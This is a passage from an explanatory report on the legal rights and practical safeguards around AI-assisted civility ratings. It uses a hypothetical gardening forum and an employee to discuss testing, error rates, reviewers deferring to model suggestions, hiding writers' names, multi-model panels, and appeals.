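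- **Colorado:** A 2024 law would give people reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal after certain adverse AI-assisted decisions. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then took up a narrower replacement with a proposed start in January 2027. This makes Colorado the least settled of the three, and a worker there should check which version applies.

The forum user has much less protection. The First Amendment restricts the government, not a private forum, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the amendment also protects many of a platform's decisions about what to publish. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. Texas and Florida passed laws that would require large platforms to explain some removals, but in *Moody* the court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts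 without resolving them.

Keller could complain that the forum broke its own terms of service, but those terms usually let the operator suspend an account at its discretion. The same company might therefore owe a user in Dublin a statement of reasons and a supervised appeal, but owe a user in Chicago only what it has promised.

### What counts as human involvement

Many of these protections depend on whether a human took part in the decision, and the laws define this very differently.

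| Rule | What it requires | How it could become nominal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No definition in the article; regulators expect someone with the authority and competence to change the decision | A manager approves every alert |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" | A manager reads only the model's summary |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Supervision by qualified staff | One person supervises thousands of appeals |
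| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | A human decides; overseers have training, authority to override and protection from dismissal | The person who decides relies on the score |
| California privacy rules, from 2027 | Someone who can interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision | The reviewer has no time to look for other information |

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "without human intervention". If that were taken literally, a single click by Keller's manager would be enough to avoid Article 22. But EU data protection regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human intervention.

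The UK text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, also requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. This gives Keller a useful argument if her manager relied on the rating and never opened the chat. The California definition is more concrete because it lists what the reviewer must do.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown, for example, that the reviewers had spoken to the drivers.

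None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review. A manager who confirms 200 alerts in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is enough time to read Keller's four sentences but not to find out about the phone calls. Even a careful review may not correct the model's mistakes. To show that a review was more than a formality, an employer would need records of what the reviewer read, whether Keller had a chance to reply and how often reviewers overruled the model.

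## Testing a rating system and handling its verdicts

Most of Ruth Keller's legal rights help her only after a rating has affected her. How far the rating can be trusted depends on checks the organisation makes beforehand, and even a small organisation can make most of them. Suppose the gardening forum that suspended her has 5,000 members, 1,000 of whom write about 20 comments each a month. Its volunteer moderators want a language model to flag the uncivil ones among those 20,000 comments.

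### Checks before the model goes live

The moderators should begin by replacing "be civil" with acts a reader can point to, such as calling another member a name, mocking a question or telling someone to leave. Anyone can check whether Keller called another member an idiot, but not whether she is "hostile". A list of acts will miss some cruelty, because a member can humiliate a beginner in polite language. The moderators could keep a general rule for such cases and apply it themselves.

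They then need local test cases. A random sample of 600 comments would show how often the model flags acceptable ones, but if 2% of comments are uncivil, the sample would contain only about 12 uncivil ones. The moderators could therefore add 100 comments that members have reported. Five members each rate all 700 alone, choosing "breaks a rule", "acceptable" or "Maybe". At 20 seconds a comment, this takes each member almost four hours.

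Even this sample gives only a rough estimate. If the model flags six of about 600 acceptable comments, the measured false-flag rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%.

Using several raters per text is worthwhile. An early version of Guerdan and colleagues' study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), simulated decisions to allow or suppress a text. Decisions based on one person's rating differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters for 30% of texts. Collecting three ratings per text improved the choice of judge model more than any other change in the simulation. Adding a "Maybe" option also helped, and one rating with that option was about as useful as three without it.

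The same version shows that doubtful cases can change an estimate a lot. A widely used collection of comments had combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. The estimated share of toxic comments doubled if just 5% of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable.

The moderators should therefore keep all five raters' answers, not just the majority answer. They could treat a comment as clearly acceptable when at least four raters accept it, and as clearly uncivil when at least four say it breaks a rule. For all other comments, the model should output "unsure".

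Human raters must not see the model's answers before giving their own, because seeing them can raise the model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) scored GPT-4's labels against labels from people who had worked alone and found an average F1 of 0.47. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Next, the moderators run each test comment nine times, three times with each of three wordings of the instructions. They should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

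For the dialect test, members who speak the varieties common on the forum write about 100 comments, each in a dialect version and a standard version. People should write both versions because Mire and colleagues found that rule-based conversion can produce very different results. The model might flag only the dialect version in ten pairs and only the standard version in two. If dialect made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time (2 × 79/4,096). This result would justify investigating but would not measure the gap precisely.

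The software can also use the nine answers to mark a comment "unsure". It might flag a comment when at least eight answers call it uncivil, pass it when at most two do, and send the rest to a moderator without a penalty. This is safer than relying on the model's stated confidence. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), every moderation model tested was overconfident. Llama and OLMo models also erred in opposite directions, one flagging too much harmless content and the other missing harmful content. Human review of the least confident half of the decisions reduced the error rate in the rest, though the amount varied between models. Half of this forum's comments would be 10,000 a month, far more than its moderators could review.

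Choosing the threshold means trading missed insults against false accusations. Say 400 of the 20,000 comments are uncivil. One setting might catch 240 of them and wrongly flag 196 of the other 19,600, or 1%. A more cautious setting might catch 140 and wrongly flag 39. The moderators can't determine by experiment how many missed insults are as bad as one false accusation.

| Step | What experiments support | What the moderators must decide |
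|---|---|---|
| List acts | Vague criteria leave raters with more than one reasonable answer | Which acts to prohibit |
| Rate local cases | Several raters and a "Maybe" option improve the test | Who rates, and how much agreement counts as clear |
| Rerun and reword | Borderline verdicts often change | How much change to tolerate |
| Compare dialects | Dialect can strongly affect ratings | Which varieties to test, and what gap is too large |
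| Set a threshold | Reviewing doubtful cases can reduce errors in the rest | How to weigh missed insults against false flags |

### How a 1% error rate adds up

A 1% false-flag rate sounds low, but members write many comments. If errors are independent, the chance that someone who writes n acceptable messages gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the false-flag rate. At 1%, the chance is 18% for 20 messages and 63% for 100. At 3%, it is 46% for 20 messages and 95% for 100.

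In practice, errors tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. A member who regularly swears at slugs may collect flags without ever insulting a person. Submitting a member's comments together can add to the problem. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model assessed many criticisms of the same scientific paper in one conversation, and its early assessments influenced later ones. Once it had misunderstood what one paper was about, it could no longer judge accurate criticisms of that paper fairly. The same could happen if a forum submits all of Keller's comments together, so it should submit each one separately, with only the conversation around it.

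The table shows why this matters for strikes. In both columns, 1,000 members write 20 acceptable comments each, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the comments overall. In the right-hand column, it flags 20% of the comments by 50 members whose style it misreads and none of the comments by other members.

| In one month | Errors spread at random | Errors concentrated on 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 200 | 200 |
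| Members with at least one | 182 | 49 |
| Members with three or more | 1 | 40 |

A forum that suspends people after three flags would suspend one innocent member in the first case and about 40 in the second. The overall error rate is the same in both, so publishing that figure alone would hide the difference.

How long strikes last also matters. If 1% of acceptable comments are flagged at random, someone who writes 20 acceptable comments a month has about a 1% chance over a year of getting three false flags in the same calendar month. If strikes never expire, the chance of reaching three by the end of the year is 43%. The forum should therefore let strikes expire, count several flags from one argument as one strike, and count only flags that a moderator has confirmed. Expiry does little for the 50 members in the right-hand column, who reach three flags within weeks, so they depend on moderators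 properly checking each flag before confirming it.

### Whether human reviewers correct the model

People often adopt a model's answer if they see it before giving their own. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations, with five workers assigned to each quotation. When they worked alone, a majority of the five agreed with 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, a majority agreed with 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. The number of quotations labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

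The workers weren't experts, and several labels could be reasonable for one quotation, so the change doesn't prove that they made more mistakes. But judgments of incivility can also have several reasonable answers, and a suggestion may have the most influence in such cases.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) found a similar pattern among five reviewers who checked AI-made video ads after judge models had marked possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75% of the claims that a product looked wrong, although only 46% of such claims matched labels from reviewers who couldn't see the models' findings. Some of the gap may come from real faults that people miss without help. The findings also made reviewers more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when the findings were hidden, but nearly as many as the others when they were visible. If a forum's moderators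 agree more after a model is added, the people running the forum could easily mistake this for greater accuracy.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured how much evidence people require before they say yes. Their 290 participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. The measure was

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes people accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A lower c means that people needed less evidence. Seeing an AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and adding an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people who knew more about the task were just as affected.

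For example, if a moderator confirms 50% of uncivil comments and 16% of acceptable ones, lowering c by 0.34 without changing the moderator's ability to tell them apart would raise those rates to 63% and 25%. On a forum where nearly all comments are acceptable, most of the extra confirmations would be mistakes. The word puzzles were very different from a forum quarrel, so the exact figures won't carry over. But the result is a reason to doubt that showing moderators the model's reasoning will make them more careful.

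People don't always defer to a model, and in Monaro's lie-detection study they tended to reject its confident accusations. Reviewers may also keep their own biases when a model helps them. In *Power Echoes* (2026), moderators settled disputes between customers and merchants. Even with AI help, they favoured the merchant more when, for example, it threatened a penalty or offered compensation. They also favoured merchants that cited an authority, a bias the study did not find in moderators working without AI. The effects were small to moderate. On the gardening forum, the powerful party might be a founding member who quotes the rules at a newcomer.

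It is better for the moderator to read the conversation and record a decision before seeing the model's verdict. Benk and Miller's results give this some support. People who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept about the same standard as people without AI. Those with the tools took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who got only a recommendation.

Moderators who record a decision before seeing the model's verdict may still abandon a correct decision if they are allowed to change it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question and then saw an AI's suggestion. When their first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 32% of the time if they had used AI before and 40% if they hadn't. Moderators therefore shouldn't be able to revise their first decision, and a second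 moderator should settle any disagreement with the model.

A moderator whose queue contains only flagged comments already knows what the model concluded. The forum can hide the model's conclusions by mixing in an equal number of unflagged comments. That doubles the work, but it also shows how much incivility the model misses. If the moderators still confirm nearly everything the model flagged, the forum can slip in a few comments that all five raters found acceptable and see whether the moderators clear them.

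### Hiding the writer's name

Removing names before rating is easy and keeps the model from reacting to a name directly, but it doesn't always hide who wrote the comment. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who had written it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same subreddit over the previous year, and about 2% for inactive users. It also varied widely by subreddit, with 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology.

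The study suggests that models recognise people whose writing was probably in the training data. Members of a small gardening forum are therefore unlikely to be recognised unless they also write a lot elsewhere. The most active users of a large public forum may be recognised, and they are also the most likely to receive false flags.

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model can name a writer when asked, but not whether the writer's identity affects its ratings. The forum can test this by submitting the same comments with the real username, an invented one and none, then checking whether the ratings differ more than they do between reruns of the same input.

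Paraphrasing comments first would only partly protect their authors' identities. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the author for 16.8% of Reddit comments before paraphrasing and 10.4% after. Paraphrasing could also change the tone, as translation could. Hiding names doesn't remove dialect, and it can remove useful context, because an insult between old friends may be a joke. Labels such as "Member A" at least show the model who is replying to whom.

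### Asking several models

If one model can be wrong, an organisation might ask nine and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

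n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is only 2.18. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence among ten open models, which together were worth 3.51 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove those models' shared errors either.

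Unanimous verdicts can therefore mislead. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they still contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People probably disagreed with each other on some of those cases. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

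People's errors overlapped less. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences. By the same formula, three people would be worth about 2.3 to 2.6, roughly as many as the nine models. This compares only the independence of their errors, and one person may be less accurate than one model, but it suggests that a forum with a difficult case would gain more by adding two moderators than by adding eight models.

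A panel can help find doubtful cases. Kohli's models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% when they didn't. The forum could treat a split vote as "unsure" and send the comment to a person, as long as it doesn't treat a unanimous vote as proof.

### Notice, reply and appeal

The forum should tell Keller what it decided and quote the words it objected to. A useful notice might read: "On 4 May you wrote, 'Only an idiot prunes a camellia in autumn.' A moderator decided that this insults another member, which rule 2 prohibits. Software flagged the comment first." Keller could then reply that she was quoting her grandmother, or that the other member had just said the same about themselves. If the notice said only that her comment scored 2 out of 5 for civility, she would have nothing specific to dispute.

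Before a serious penalty, the person being judged should have a chance to reply, and the moderator should read the reply together with the original conversation. A moderator who has already seen a low score and a persuasive explanation may not read the reply fairly. For the same reason, any appeal should go to someone who has seen neither the score nor the first moderator's reasons. This is a reasonable precaution but not an established remedy, because the evidence for it comes from the experiments on deference rather than from tests of appeals.

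The forum should also publish its error rates, but successful appeals are a poor way to estimate them. In the earlier example with 240 correct flags and 196 false ones, 45% of the flags are wrong. If only a tenth of the people wrongly flagged appeal, and all of them win, about 20 flags are reversed, which is under 5% of all flags. Moderators can get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of flagged and unflagged comments each month, without seeing which were flagged. The forum can then report false flags and missed violations separately, and for each dialect or language if the numbers are large enough.

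In the second part of EFF's series on automated moderation, York and McSherry recommend several of the same safeguards. They want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, and let users explain the context in an appeal to a human who decides promptly. They also want automation to help moderators rather than replace them, and they ask lawmakers not to require automation. They endorse the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that let companies automate removals or suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the system's accuracy, even if humans review the results.

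These recommendations don't give a number for "sufficiently high", and they don't rule out sending a human appeal to someone who is looking at the model's verdict. A forum would have to settle both points itself.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, announced research and invited public comments in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October. It hasn't yet proposed principles for language models. Its questions cover when cases should go to people, how appeals should work, how to test and audit the models, and how they compare with human reviewers and older classifiers. EFF's list omits that last comparison, which matters because a flawed model may still be better than what it replaces.

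The two organisations differ most in their expectations. In the first part of its series, EFF accepts that automation could spare people from reviewing horrific material and might become more accurate, but says "the jury is still out". In the second part, it stresses failures in Arabic and in languages with less training data. The Oversight Board lists better moderation in such languages and clearer explanations for users among the potential benefits. Sabadin and colleagues' results for Arabic support EFF's caution for now. However, they tested open systems, while the Board has early, confidential access to Meta's and may learn things that outsiders can't. Outsiders will be able to check the Board's conclusions only if it publishes the figures behind them.

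### Safeguards that fit the consequence

The safeguards should grow with the harm a mistake would cause. A volunteer forum, for example, can't hold a hearing over every deleted comment and doesn't need to. The grading below is a judgment, and organisations could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere.

| Consequence | What the rating may do | What the person should get |
|---|---|---|
| Private nudge before posting | Trigger the nudge automatically | Freedom to ignore it, and no record |
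| Comment held for review | Hold the comment for a short time | A prompt decision by a moderator who hasn't seen the score |
| Comment removed | Put the comment in a moderator's queue | Notice, the quoted words and a human appeal |
| Suspension or written warning | Prompt someone to read the whole exchange | A chance to reply first, and an appeal to someone who hasn't seen the score |
| Permanent ban or dismissal | Prompt an investigation, but not count as evidence | The full evidence, time to answer it and a decision that stands without the rating |

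The last row gives an employer a simple test. If the manager deleted every rating from Keller's file and the remaining evidence no longer justified dismissing her, the dismissal would depend on ratings that can't support it. An employer that has emails, witnesses and Keller's reply can decide the case on those.

A forum should make an exception for a credible threat, hiding it at once and reviewing it afterwards, since waiting could do more harm than wrongly hiding a post for a few hours. Nudges also need the dialect test, even though each one does little damage. A member who gets "Are you sure you want to post this?" on every second comment, while others never see it, may reasonably conclude that the forum doesn't want them. A nudge at work is private only if the employer keeps no log of it.

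If the forum has only two active moderators, it can't provide independent appeals or confirm hundreds of flags a month. It can still use the model for nudges and for a short queue set at the cautious threshold, and suspend someone only when a member has reported the case and both moderators have read it.
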